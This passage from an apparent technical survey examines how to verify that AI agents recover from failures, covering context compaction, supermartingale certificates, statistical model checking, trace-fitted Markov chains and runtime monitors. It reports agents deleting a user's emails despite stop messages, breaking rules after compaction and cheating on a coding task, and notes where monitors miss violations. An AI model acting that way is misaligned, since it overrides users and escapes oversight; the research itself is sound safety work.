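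If mistakes are independent, 21 correct answers out of 34 correspond to about one mistake in 400 calls. At that rate, an agent counting to 210 in the prime-loop system would avoid mistakes in only about 59% of attempts. In theory, an eight-bit counter recovers that system with certainty, but an agent that counts in its context loses that guarantee. An engineer can restore it by having an ordinary program count instead.

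The result also depended on which text the scaffold kept. Success fell sharply when the scaffold removed the model's earlier reasoning from the context. Putting the same text back as part of the model's ordinary replies didn't help, and those runs usually failed within 12 to 24 calls. Some providers reject the reasoning when the scaffold sends it back, so two agents with the same weights can be different controllers.

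### What summaries leave out

A long task eventually fills the context window. Most scaffolds then use compaction, in which a model summarises the work so far and the summary replaces the old context. Compaction is a memory update that merges many memory states into far fewer. Merging contexts does no harm if they call for the same actions in future, but a context with a safety instruction often calls for different actions from one without it.

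Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described such a case in February 2026, in posts that Willison (2026) reproduces. Yue had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act without her approval. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. During compaction, she wrote, the agent "lost my original instruction". It started deleting emails in bulk and continued despite several messages telling it to stop, so Yue had to run to the computer that hosted it.

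The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes this explanation to Yue herself. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every instruction to be proactive that she could find in the agent's files, and hadn't worked out whether she had missed one. The lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the messages to stop that Yue sent after it began deleting emails.

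The incident prompted a controlled experiment, reported in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In each of 100 sessions, a gpt-oss-120b agent was instructed to suggest which emails to delete and wait for permission. It deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it received a message such as "continue" and deleted emails in 30 sessions. The instruction survived in 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75.

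*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found the same pattern with seven models and rules such as a ban on sending email outside the company. No model broke a rule while the rule was visible, but after one compaction the models broke rules in 30% of episodes. Chen set a tight word limit for the summaries, which makes losing the rule more likely. The rule survived in 88% of summaries when the limit was 300 words, but in only 23% when it was 15.

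Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows how often the acting model broke the rule, with 15 episodes for each combination.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM rarely broke a rule after reading its own summary, but broke one about half the time after reading a summary by DeepSeek or Claude. In the theory's terms, the failures came mainly from the memory update σᵤ, not the action choice σₐ. Testing how well a model follows rules it can see would miss most of these failures.

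Ordinary benchmarks can miss these failures too. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long tasks such as rebuilding a program from scratch. For two models with windows of about a million tokens, scores hardly changed whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. These agents kept their work in files, so they could reread any details of their progress that the summary left out.

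In the program-building task, the agent had to write its own implementation without copying the original program or using the internet. These three rules appeared only in the first message. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of them, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the scaffold's instructions were to keep important constraints in the summary. In this set-up, nothing restores a rule once a summary has omitted it. If every compaction has at least some fixed positive chance of losing the rule, an endless run loses it with probability 1.

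About 36% of the rules survived ten summaries, but less than 3% would have survived if every summary had omitted the remaining rules at the same rate as the first. Differences between models may explain the slower loss, since Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The lost rules don't explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

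Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary omitted 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often tell from its files what it is building, but the files usually don't record an instruction not to touch something.

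Storing rules separately prevents most of this loss. Wang and colleagues built a tool that extracts users' constraints and attaches them to every summary. The tool retained over 90% of the constraints, while ordinary compaction retained an average of 17%. Chen found that models never broke a rule if the scaffold reinserted it after compaction, which took about 47 tokens. Compaction also did no harm when the rule was in the system message, which many scaffolds preserve word for word.

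But an agent may disobey an instruction that is in its context. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, perhaps because some summaries had already described the task as deleting emails.

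## Proving recovery from samples of an unknown system

Even if an agent keeps the right instructions in its context, the server's response to its repairs is still uncertain. Akshay and colleagues ask what can be proved about one fixed controller from samples that show only what happened after each action. They look for a proof that a checker can verify one state at a time.

### A score that falls on average

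Formally, a ranking supermartingale, the falling score mentioned for fully observed systems, is a function V that gives every state a score of at least zero. For some fixed c > 0 and every state s outside the safe region, it must satisfy

V(s) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s) · V(s′) + c,

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and P(s′ | s) is the transition probability under the controller.

Suppose that a failed server is either down or degraded. When it is down, a restart makes it degraded with probability 1/2 and otherwise changes nothing. When it is degraded, a repair makes it healthy with probability 1/2, brings it down with probability 1/4 and otherwise changes nothing. Scores of 5 for down, 3 for degraded and 0 for healthy meet the condition with c = 1:

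- From down, the average next score is 1/2 × 5 + 1/2 × 3 = 4.
- From degraded, it is 1/2 × 0 + 1/4 × 5 + 1/4 × 3 = 2.

A single repair can raise the score from 3 to 5, but the average still falls by 1.

To see why such a score proves recovery, stop each run when it reaches the safe region, and let τ be the number of steps it takes. Over the first k steps, the expected score falls by at least c times the expected number of steps taken before stopping, E[min(τ, k)]. The score started at V(s) and can't drop below zero, so

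c · E[min(τ, k)] ≤ V(s).

If q is the probability that the system never recovers, the runs that never recover make the expectation at least qk. So q is at most V(s)/(ck) for every k, and therefore q = 0. Letting k grow also shows that the expected recovery time is at most V(s)/c.

In a finite chain that recovers with probability 1 from every state, the expected recovery time is such a score. The block argument for fully observed systems shows that this time is finite. Each step takes one unit of time, so the expected time from a state is 1 plus the average expected time from the next state. The score therefore falls by exactly 1 per step on average. The scores 5 and 3 above are these expected times.

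The converse fails for some systems with infinitely many states. For example, the queue with p = 1/2 has no ranking supermartingale because its expected recovery time is infinite.

### Every state and every memory state

The condition must hold at every state outside the safe region, including states the controller never enters. The restart-only controller from the first toy server never loses the data, but if the model contains the lost state, no score can satisfy the condition, because the lost state leads only to itself and its score never falls.

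The remedy is to leave out the states that the controller can't reach. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) requires the condition only inside an invariant, a set that contains every reachable state. A graph search finds a suitable set if the model is finite and known. When the model is unknown, the invariant is a guess, because an unobserved transition may lead out of it.

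For a controller with memory, we give a score to each pair of a system state and a memory state. Suppose an agent repairs a server by alternating between fixes A and B, and only A can cure the fault, with probability 1/2 per attempt. If the score is the expected number of steps to recovery, it is 3 when A comes next and 4 when B comes next. Fix B leaves the server unchanged, but the score falls from 4 to 3 because the memory state now selects A. A score based only on the server's state could not fall at that step.

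With m memory states, the number of pairs of system state and memory state can be m times the number of system states, and an observer has to know which pair the system is in. A scaffold that stores its current stage as one of a fixed set of values can log that value. If the memory state is the full text of a context window, there are too many pairs to sample them all.

### A transition that nobody has seen

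Akshay and colleagues use a three-state system to show that samples alone can't prove recovery. The system starts out failed. The first repair succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the system stuck. Each later repair succeeds with probability e and otherwise changes nothing. The system recovers with probability 1 if e is above zero, but if e is zero, it never recovers once stuck.

With probability at least (1 − p)(1 − e)^(N−1), the first N samples show the system getting stuck and then staying stuck. These samples look the same whether e is zero or merely small. To see a recovery from the stuck state with probability at least 1 − δ, an observer therefore needs

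N ≥ 1 + ln(δ/(1 − p)) / ln(1 − e)

samples. With p = 0, e = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05, this is about 30,000. With e equal to one in a million, it is about three million. A budget that depends only on δ and the numbers of states and actions would be the same for every e, so some e is always too small for it. Fitting a model with smoothing, which gives unseen transitions a small positive probability, would simply assume that the stuck system can recover.

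The argument works for checking a proposed score. Scores of 2 for failed, 1 for stuck and 0 for recovered satisfy the condition for every positive e, with c = e, and violate it if e is zero. A checker therefore has to determine whether e is positive or zero. Akshay and colleagues also conclude that nobody can produce a correct score before seeing the rare transition, but their proof of this has a gap, because a learner could propose 2, 1 and 0 without taking any samples and would be right whenever a correct score exists.

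A pair of systems closes the gap. Both have two unsafe states, a and b. In one system a leads to b, and b leads to safety. In the other b leads to a, and a leads to safety. Each of these transitions has probability e, and otherwise nothing changes. A correct score must be higher for a in one system and higher for b in the other. Until a rare transition appears, the samples are identical, so for at least one of the systems the learner's score is wrong with probability at least 1/2. The learner therefore needs at least

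ln(2δ) / ln(1 − e)

samples, or about 23,000 for the same e and δ. No budget set by the size of the system is enough for this task either.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, had already derived this formula for learning a policy. In their pair of systems, one action can lead to the goal and another to a trap, each with the same small probability, and the two actions swap roles between the systems. They study goals written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". They apply the standard of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which requires the learner to come within any chosen tolerance of the best policy, with any chosen confidence, from a number of samples polynomial in the size of the system and the precision required.

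Yang and colleagues prove that a guarantee from samples is possible exactly when, for some fixed N, the first N steps of any run determine whether it meets the goal. "Healthy within 100 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually healthy", "healthy again and again" and "healthy from some point on" do not.

A deadline makes testing easy too. If a controller recovers the system before the deadline in all of 299 independent test runs, we can be 95% confident that it misses the deadline less than 1% of the time. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of states or the transition probabilities, but it does require the failures in the test runs to be typical of those the agent will meet later.

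### Learning a certificate when p_min is known

A known lower bound, p_min, on every non-zero transition probability limits the chance of missing a transition in a given number of samples. For example, if p_min is 0.01, the chance of not observing a given transition in 299 samples from its starting state is less than 5%.

It also limits the expected recovery time. Let D be the greatest distance from any state to the safe region, counted in steps along the shortest path. From every state, the system recovers within D steps with probability at least p_min^D, so Akshay and colleagues obtain

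expected recovery time ≤ D / p_min^D.

For D = 5 and p_min = 0.1, the bound is 500,000 steps. How close a real system comes to this bound depends on what happens when a step fails. If each step succeeds with probability 0.1 and a failure changes nothing, recovery from distance 5 takes 50 steps on average. If every failure instead sends the system back to distance 5, recovery requires five successes in a row, which takes 111,110 steps on average.

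To produce a certificate, Akshay and colleagues estimate all the transition probabilities from samples and compute the expected recovery times in the learned model. These times are a valid score for the learned model, but the real probabilities are slightly different. Let η be the sum of all the errors in the learned probabilities, ignoring their signs, and let B be the highest score. At any state, the average next score in the real system differs from the one in the learned model by at most B · η. The score falls by 1 in the learned model, so in the real system it falls by at least

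1 − B · η.

The certificate therefore transfers to the real system if η is below 1/B. To say in advance how small η must be, we need a limit on B, the longest expected recovery time in the learned model. The real system's p_min doesn't apply to that model directly, because an estimated probability may be too low. But if no estimate is off by more than p_min/2, every transition on a shortest path keeps a probability of at least p_min/2. The condition then becomes

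η < (p_min/2)^D / D.

For D = 5 and p_min = 0.1, the total error must be below 6.25 × 10⁻⁸. Estimating even one probability near 0.1 with a standard error that small takes about 23 trillion samples, or 730 years at a thousand samples per second.

Akshay and colleagues then used seven small systems to test how demanding the condition is. They computed the score on one model and changed that model's probabilities slightly to obtain the "true" system.

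| System | Total error η | Highest score B | Guaranteed fall, 1 − Bη | Smallest actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle, every forward probability 0.01 | 0.0167 | 200 | −2.333 | 0.500 |
| Cycle, one forward probability 0.01 | 0.020 | 82.5 | −0.650 | 0.783 |
| Cycle, every forward probability 0.1 | 0.020 | 20 | 0.600 | 0.933 |
| Five states without cycles | 0.010 | 3.1 | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| 3 × 3 grid | 0.010 | 5.0 | 0.950 | 0.998 |
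| Chain of six states | 0.010 | 15.7 | 0.843 | 0.997 |
| 100 states | 0.010 | 10,667 | −105.667 | 0.958 |

The score was valid on the true system in all seven cases, including the three for which the theory gave no guarantee. The experimenters picked one set of changes for each system, so the results don't cover the worst changes of the same size.

The guarantee is so cautious because it multiplies the highest score of any state by the sum of the errors across all states. An error at one state matters only if it shifts probability between next states with very different scores. In the 100-state system, one state has a score of about 10,661, and the average score after the next step is about 10,660 in both models. Its transitions evidently lead mostly to states with similar scores, so small errors in them hardly change the average.

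### Using distances instead of probabilities

The number of samples this method needs grows exponentially with D, and Akshay and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth is necessary. It isn't necessary if the observer can sample every state at will, because a cruder score doesn't require accurate probabilities.

For D = 5 and p_min = 0.1, we can score each state by its distance from the safe region:

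| Distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 100,000 | 110,000 | 111,000 | 111,100 | 111,110 |

From distance 3, for example, the system moves to distance 2 with probability at least 0.1. Whatever else happens, the next score is at most 111,110. The average next score is therefore at most

0.1 × 110,000 + 0.9 × 111,110 = 110,999,

which is 1 less than the current score. The same calculation works at every other distance. These scores are the expected recovery times in the worst case, where every failure sends the system back to distance 5.

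To use this score, an observer needs to see only one transition from each unsafe state that reduces the distance. With five unsafe states, 44 samples from each, or 220 in total instead of many trillions, are enough to see all of these transitions with probability at least 95%. If some state still has no observed path to safety, the observer knows that the proof is incomplete and can keep sampling. The score is exponentially large, so it gives only a loose upper bound on recovery time, but the number of samples no longer depends exponentially on D.

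An observer of a deployed agent usually can't choose which state the system is in. Suppose every run starts at distance D = 5, each step succeeds with probability 0.1, and every failure sends the system back to the start. The system then takes an average of 11,110 steps to first reach distance 1, and a total of 111,110 to complete the last step. If the observer must see that last step to confirm recovery, the average wait grows exponentially with D. Certification is therefore much faster in a test environment where engineers can create each failure on purpose.

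### Estimating the probability of recovery

Statistical model checking instead simulates many runs and estimates the probability that a run meets the goal. The main difficulty is deciding when to stop a run that hasn't recovered yet.

Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, illustrate this with a system that moves into a pair of states and keeps visiting both. The overall probability of reaching the goal is 0.5 if the pair has no exit, and 1 if it has an exit to the goal, however rare. With p_min = 0.01, an observer who has seen each state about 500 times without an exit can be 99% confident that there is none, and can stop the run. An earlier method fixed the length of the runs in advance, which required a number of steps exponential in the number of states.

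A run may pass through several sets of states that look closed but aren't. Daca and colleagues therefore require more visits each time a new candidate set appears, so that the total probability of error stays below the chosen limit.

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) extends the idea to systems where a controller, and possibly an opponent, makes choices. Its algorithm returns an interval that contains the best achievable probability with the chosen confidence. The algorithm ran for 30 minutes on each of 16 benchmarks. Given only p_min, it returned an interval narrower than 0.1 on six benchmarks, but on five the interval still covered the whole range from 0 to 1. When it was also given the number of possible outcomes of each action, the interval was narrower than 0.1 on all 16.

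In a model of a wireless network, the algorithm visited every state whether or not it was told how many outcomes each action could have. The interval was 0.87 wide without these numbers and had zero width with them. Once an algorithm has seen as many different outcomes as an action can have, it no longer needs to allow for a hidden one. An engineer might be able to supply these numbers for an agent's tools, for example if a command can return only one of three status codes and nothing else about its effect varies.

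Even these results were a large practical advance, because an earlier algorithm would have needed at least 10¹⁷ steps on each benchmark before its first update. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) presents a revised version of that algorithm, mainly to establish what is possible in principle, and leaves special methods for rare events to future work.

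As with the POMDP approximations, a narrow interval just below 1 for the recovery probability doesn't settle whether recovery is almost sure. A valid certificate does, but one built from samples can be wrong. If the learning procedure has 95% confidence, at least 95% of its uses produce a valid proof that the controller recovers with probability 1. This doesn't mean that the controller recovers in 95% of episodes. If the proof is wrong, the controller might never recover from some states.

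*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) gives an algorithm that learns a near-optimal policy for goals such as returning to health again and again, if the system's recurrence time is known. This is the number of steps after which a run has, with high probability, visited every state of some recurrent class twice. The algorithm tracks progress towards the goal with a finite automaton, which then serves as the controller's memory.

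They also show how to bound the recurrence time when only p_min is known. With n states and a tolerance of ε, it is at most

2n · ln(ε/2) / ln(1 − p_minⁿ).

For six states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this is about 44 million steps. The number of steps grows exponentially with the number of states, so for larger systems an engineer would need a better estimate of the recurrence time from another source.

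### Certificates for known or partly known models

Most work on ranking supermartingales assumes that the model is known. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network to produce the score for a control system whose controller may also be a neural network. It then verifies the score formally, so the proof doesn't depend on how well the training went. The score also gives a bound on the time the system takes to stabilise. But the verification uses the system's equations and noise distribution, which a buyer with only samples doesn't have.

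Some methods need only partial knowledge of the system. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) covers systems with known equations and unknown noise, and leaves unknown equations to future work. Mallik and Žikelić allow the transition probabilities to depend on unknown parameters within a known range. They treat the parameters as a part of the state that never changes, so one formula gives a score for every parameter value in the range. For example, if a restart works with an unknown probability u between 0.3 and 0.5, a failed server's score of 1/u falls by 1 on average with each restart attempt, for any u in that range.

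In their framework, the controller may also depend on the parameters. This doesn't matter when certifying a fixed controller, which ignores the parameters. But a proof that a suitable controller exists for each parameter value doesn't help an agent that can't find out the true value, as with the hidden faults in multiple-environment MDPs.

They also adapt the score to prove recovery with a target probability below 1. For a target of at least 0.9, the score must start at 1 or below, and it only needs to fall on average while it is at most 10. The probability that it ever reaches 10 is then at most 1/10, and if it never does, the system recovers.

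A valid score can give a very loose bound on the expected recovery time. In one of Mallik and Žikelić's examples, a system has to move from position 2 or 3 to position 90. For one parameter value in the certified range, it advances by 0.6 per step on average and arrives in about 150 steps. The score their program found falls by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ per step, which proves only that the expected time is at most about six trillion steps.

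### Watching for a broken certificate

An engineer who has a certificate for a model can also check the certificate while the real system runs. One observed step can't show that the certificate is invalid, because a valid score may rise by chance. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) therefore accumulate evidence over many steps through betting. A monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets at each step that the score will fall by less than the certificate requires. If the certificate is valid, the monitor's wealth can't grow on average. When the monitor raises an alarm at a wealth of 20, Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm to 1/20, however long the monitor runs.

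Suppose a certificate gives a stuck server a score of 10,000, because each repair works with probability 0.0001 in the model. In reality no repair works, so the score stays the same when it should fall by 1 per step on average. A monitor that always bets the maximum multiplies its wealth by 10,000/9,999 at each step, so it raises the alarm after about 30,000 steps. An observer needed the same number of samples to see the rare transition in the three-state system, so betting doesn't avoid the problem of rare transitions.

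In the experiments, the monitors often missed small violations. When the experimenters weakened one controller by 5%, three versions of the monitor each raised an alarm in 12 to 19 of 50 runs. When they weakened it by 20%, all three did so in every run, typically after 1,300 to 2,300 observations. A long run without an alarm therefore doesn't prove that the certificate is valid.

An alarm also does not prove that recovery will fail. In another example, a robot moves towards a target in small steps and sometimes slips backwards. If a slope makes slipping slightly more likely, the robot advances too slowly to satisfy the certificate, but it still reaches the target with probability 1.

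### Who could supply p_min

Daca and colleagues call knowing p_min a light assumption in many realistic settings. Someone can know p_min without observing the system. For example, chemists often know limits on reaction rates, and a program can read the smallest probability from the source code of a model written in the PRISM model checker's language.

Nobody knows a positive lower bound on the transition probabilities of the open internet. Websites change their behaviour, outages follow no published distribution, and other people respond to what the agent does. Transition probabilities that change over time may have no positive lower bound. Watching for longer doesn't establish one either, because the bound must also cover transitions that haven't appeared yet.

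The agent adds rare transitions of its own. If a language model makes a certain tool call once in a billion steps, p_min for the combined chain of agent and server is at most one in a billion, even if the server is perfectly predictable. Akshay and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a deterministic policy. A scaffold could avoid it during recovery by running a fixed repair procedure instead of having the model choose each action.

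The score based on distances requires a lower bound on the probability of only one transition from each state, one that leads closer to safety, rather than a full p_min. All other transitions can be arbitrarily rare, provided they lead to states on the list. An operator could obtain such a bound for a repair they control, such as restoring a server from a backup, by testing it many times in each listed state.

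It is harder to guarantee that the list of states is complete. Engineers can restrict what an agent can change on a closed server, but on the open internet it might send a customer's data to a stranger or make a payment that nobody can reverse. If the model has no state for such an outcome, a certificate can be valid for every state in the model without covering that outcome.

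## Markov models fitted to agent traces

A certificate needs a complete list of states, which nobody can write out for an agent whose memory state is the full text of its context window. But every run leaves a trace, a log of what the agent did and observed. Several tools use traces to build a small Markov chain that models the agent and its environment together, then use the chain to compute how likely the agent is to succeed or to do harm.

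*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Each step of the log is converted to a state by three predicates (yes-or-no questions): is the stove on, is the robot in the kitchen, and has it been away too long? This gives at most eight states. The tool then counts how often one state follows another. The robot was in the kitchen with the stove off at 184 steps, and at 31 of those the stove was on one step later, so the estimated probability of that transition is 31/184, or about 17%.

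Researchers abstracted traces this way before language-model agents existed. *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (2016) starts with a single predicate, taken from the property to be checked, and uses it to turn each logged run into a string of zeros and ones.

### Predicting unsafe behaviour

ProbGuard monitors the agent as it runs. At each step it identifies the current state and looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe from there. If that probability is below a threshold θ, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

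Some possible transitions may be missing from the traces, so ProbGuard smooths the counts. An expert first lists the transitions that are valid. If the traces contain nᵢ transitions from state i, of which nᵢⱼ lead to state j, and the expert lists kᵢ valid transitions from i, then each valid transition gets the probability

(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ),

and all others get zero. The expert can declare, for example, that a car never goes from "collided" to "reached its destination".

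The learning loop records a run, updates the counts and checks whether it has enough data. It is meant to stop when the computed probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one, with a chosen confidence. An error of η in the transition probabilities can change the computed probability by up to B · η, where B is calculated by the tool from the learned chain. The amount of data required grows with B².

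In the household tasks, B was at most 481, and the rule required between 530 and 100,000 traces for ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence. In the driving tasks, B was between 10⁷ and 10⁸ because the car stays in the same abstract state for more than 99.9% of steps. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues therefore used raw frequencies without smoothing for the driving tasks. This gives a weaker guarantee, which covers only a single property and needs 185 to 1,016 traces.

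To test whether the monitor is useful with little data, the experiments used only 30 traces per scenario, which is too few for either guarantee to apply. Even with enough traces, the guarantees would still depend on the assumption that the next state depends only on the current abstract state.

The driving study used Apollo, a driving system that contains no language model. With θ = 0.3, ProbGuard warned of the violation in all seven scenarios and raised no false alarms on separate safe runs. The earliest warning came 15.84 seconds before the violation, but three came less than a second before. One of these came 0.01 seconds before, and the monitor takes about 0.1 seconds to run. Higher thresholds gave earlier warnings, but the false-alarm rate rose to 75% at θ = 0.5 and 100% at θ = 0.7.

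In the household study, the agent used the language model GPT-4o mini.

| Response to a predicted risk | Threshold θ | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Add a warning to the prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings did better on both measures than stopping the agent at θ = 0.5. Neither study measured whether agents returned to a safe state after reaching an unsafe one.

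### Predicting success

TraceToChain, the tool in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), estimates how likely an agent is to finish its task within a given number of steps. It describes each step of a trace by features such as the type of tool and the error code, and groups similar steps into clusters. Each of the m clusters becomes a state. The chain also has two end states, success and fatal failure. If v marks the starting state, Q holds the transition probabilities between clusters and r holds each cluster's probability of moving directly to success, then the probability of success within d steps is

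R(d) = v r + v Q r + v Q² r + ⋯ + v Q^(d−1) r.

The chain has to pass two tests before anyone relies on this number. The order test checks whether using the previous state as well as the current one would improve the predictions enough to justify the extra parameters. The fit test compares the times at which successful runs finished with the times the chain predicts. In 15 artificial data sets where the next state depended on the last two, every chain passed the fit test but failed the order test. In all 30 data sets that came from an ordinary Markov chain, the fitted chain passed both tests.

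The main experiment covered seven frameworks named after agent designs and benchmarks such as ReAct and AutoGPT. For each framework, the experimenters generated 400 runs, fitted a Markov chain to half of them and compared its predictions with the other half. The predicted and observed probabilities of success differed by at most 0.053 for every number of steps up to 50.

However, these runs were synthetic, drawn from a true Markov chain with noise added to the features. The experiment shows that TraceToChain can recover a Markov chain when one exists, but it can't show that real agents behave like one. The paper leaves raw traces from agent benchmarks, such as the software engineering benchmark SWE-bench, to future work.

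### What smoothing decides

In a finite chain, whether recovery is almost sure depends only on which transitions have nonzero probability. How the model handles transitions that never appear in the traces can therefore determine the answer regardless of the data.

TraceToChain adds one imaginary transition from every cluster to every cluster and to both end states. In a chain with m clusters, a cluster with c recorded transitions therefore has a probability of at least 1/(c + m + 2) of moving to fatal failure, so the fitted chain never gives success a probability of 1. Suppose that all 200 runs of an agent succeed and that the chain has a single cluster. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure gives a probability of success of 201/202, or about 0.995. More successful runs would bring this closer to 1.

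The imaginary transitions also add exits to states that have none. Suppose that 95 of 100 runs go straight from "working" to success. The other five get stuck for 100 steps, until the operator ends the runs. The stuck state has 500 recorded transitions, all back to itself. Smoothing adds one transition each to "working", success and failure. In the fitted chain, a stuck agent eventually succeeds with probability 0.66, even though no run ever left that state. The chain passes both of TraceToChain's tests, because the fit test uses only successful runs and the order test detects no dependence on earlier states.

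With ProbGuard's kind of smoothing, the expert's list of allowed moves determines whether recovery is almost sure. If the list is exactly right, a graph search through it is enough to answer that question, without the traces. But a list of what is physically possible includes moves that a particular agent would never make. For example, if the expert allows a move from "degraded" to "data lost" because a rebuild could cause it, the smoothed chain includes that risk even for an agent that only restarts.

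Smoothing can also make ProbGuard's basic query uninformative, because the query has no time limit. If every state has a path to an unsafe state, the probability of staying safe forever is zero. The model needs a safe way for the run to end, or the query needs a time limit.

Raw frequencies have the opposite problem, because they give every unseen transition a probability of zero. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) fitted a chain to 20 runs of an agent that tries to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer. All 20 runs succeeded, so every path in the chain leads to success, but an agent that fails up to 14% of the time could plausibly produce the same 20 successes. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the paths they observed.

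### When one state covers two situations

Even with unlimited data and no smoothing, a fitted chain can make an unrecoverable state look recoverable. Suppose an online service denies an agent access. In 80% of cases the agent's access token has expired, and each retry renews it with probability 1/2. In the other 20% someone has revoked the token, and no retry will work. The log records "access denied" in both cases, so the chain represents them as one state.

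The operator records 100 runs, ending each after at most ten attempts. The 80 runs with expired tokens take about 160 attempts in total, and almost all succeed. The 20 runs with revoked tokens add 200 failed attempts. The merged state has about 80 successes in 360 attempts, which gives each attempt a success probability of 2/9, so eventual success has probability 1 in the chain.

| Attempts allowed | True probability of success | Fitted chain |
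|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.222 |
| 5 | 0.775 | 0.715 |
| 10 | 0.799 | 0.919 |
| No limit | 0.800 | 1 |

If the operator had waited for 100 attempts before ending a run, the estimate would have been about 0.04 per attempt instead of 0.22, and recovery would still have had probability 1 in the chain. Merging the expired-token and revoked-token cases into one state resembles the mistake of treating a belief support as a single MDP state. The exactness condition of Koohestani and colleagues would forbid the merge, because a retry can succeed only if the token is expired rather than revoked.

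TraceToChain's fit test would reject this chain because it predicts that successes come much later than they do in the log. But if only two tokens in 100 were revoked, the predictions would be close enough to the log to pass, and recovery would still look certain from the raw counts.

Restarting the agent from scratch doesn't help if the hidden cause persists. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that when repeated runs share a hidden condition, the probability that at least one succeeds is no higher than if the runs were independent. In the token example, the average first-attempt success rate is 0.4. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed with probability 0.994, but the true probability is 0.799.

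ATLAS can separate some situations that look the same in the log. A language model first sorts actions and observations into categories. A learning algorithm called Alergia then arranges the runs in a tree and merges only those points after which the agent and its environment behave similarly. "Access denied for the first time" and "access denied for the eighth time" could become different states, because a retry often works after the first denial but almost never after the eighth. With enough runs, the chain would contain a state that no run leaves. With few runs, the algorithm may not have enough evidence to keep the two points apart. If the language model puts two different error messages in the same category, the algorithm can't recover the distinction.

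### When the agent or its inputs change

A language model's next action can depend on much more than the current abstract state. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) measures how much a model's earlier behaviour in a conversation affects whether it repeats that behaviour. The latest turn has by far the largest effect, but earlier turns matter too. A chain whose states include the last two or three turns would capture more of this dependence, but it would have many more states and need far more data.

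Even weak dependence on history can affect whether recovery is certain. Suppose an agent becomes less willing to retry each time a repair fails. If its chances of success fall quickly enough, as in the earlier example (1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on), half of all runs never recover. A fitted chain replaces these falling chances with one average, which makes repeated attempts look certain to succeed. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues name the Markov assumption as a main threat to their results, and note that their sampling guarantee doesn't cover an abstraction that leaves out something important.

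The traces also describe only one version of the agent. ProbGuard collects them before deployment and doesn't update the chain while it monitors. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of methods for validating agents, concludes that static testing is not enough once systems adapt after deployment. ProbGuard's warnings also change the agent's behaviour, so a chain learned from runs without warnings may not describe how the agent behaves after a warning.

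*Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives a formula for estimating the effect of a small, local change, such as a fallback tool. Suppose a run visits a certain state three times on average, and the new tool redirects 1% of the transitions from that state. They used to lead to a state with a 40% chance of eventual success, and now lead to one with an 80% chance. Overall success then rises by about

3 × 0.01 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.012.

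The paper recommends using this calculation to decide which changes are worth a new benchmark run. A new language model may change the transitions from every state, in which case the operator needs new traces.

Attackers are a harder problem because they choose their inputs. ProbGuard's learning procedure draws inputs uniformly at random by default. A message that tricks the agent into deleting files might appear once in a million random inputs, but an attacker can send it every time. A suitable model would let an opponent choose the inputs, as in the stochastic games discussed earlier.

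*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to compute upper bounds on the probability that an agent breaks a security policy, without assuming that the errors of different checks are independent. Suppose that two filters each miss 1% of private data, and data leaks only if both miss it. The risk of a leak is 0.01% if their errors are independent but 1% if they miss the same items, so a sound bound must be at least 1%. An attacker may still find inputs on which both filters fail much more than 1% of the time.

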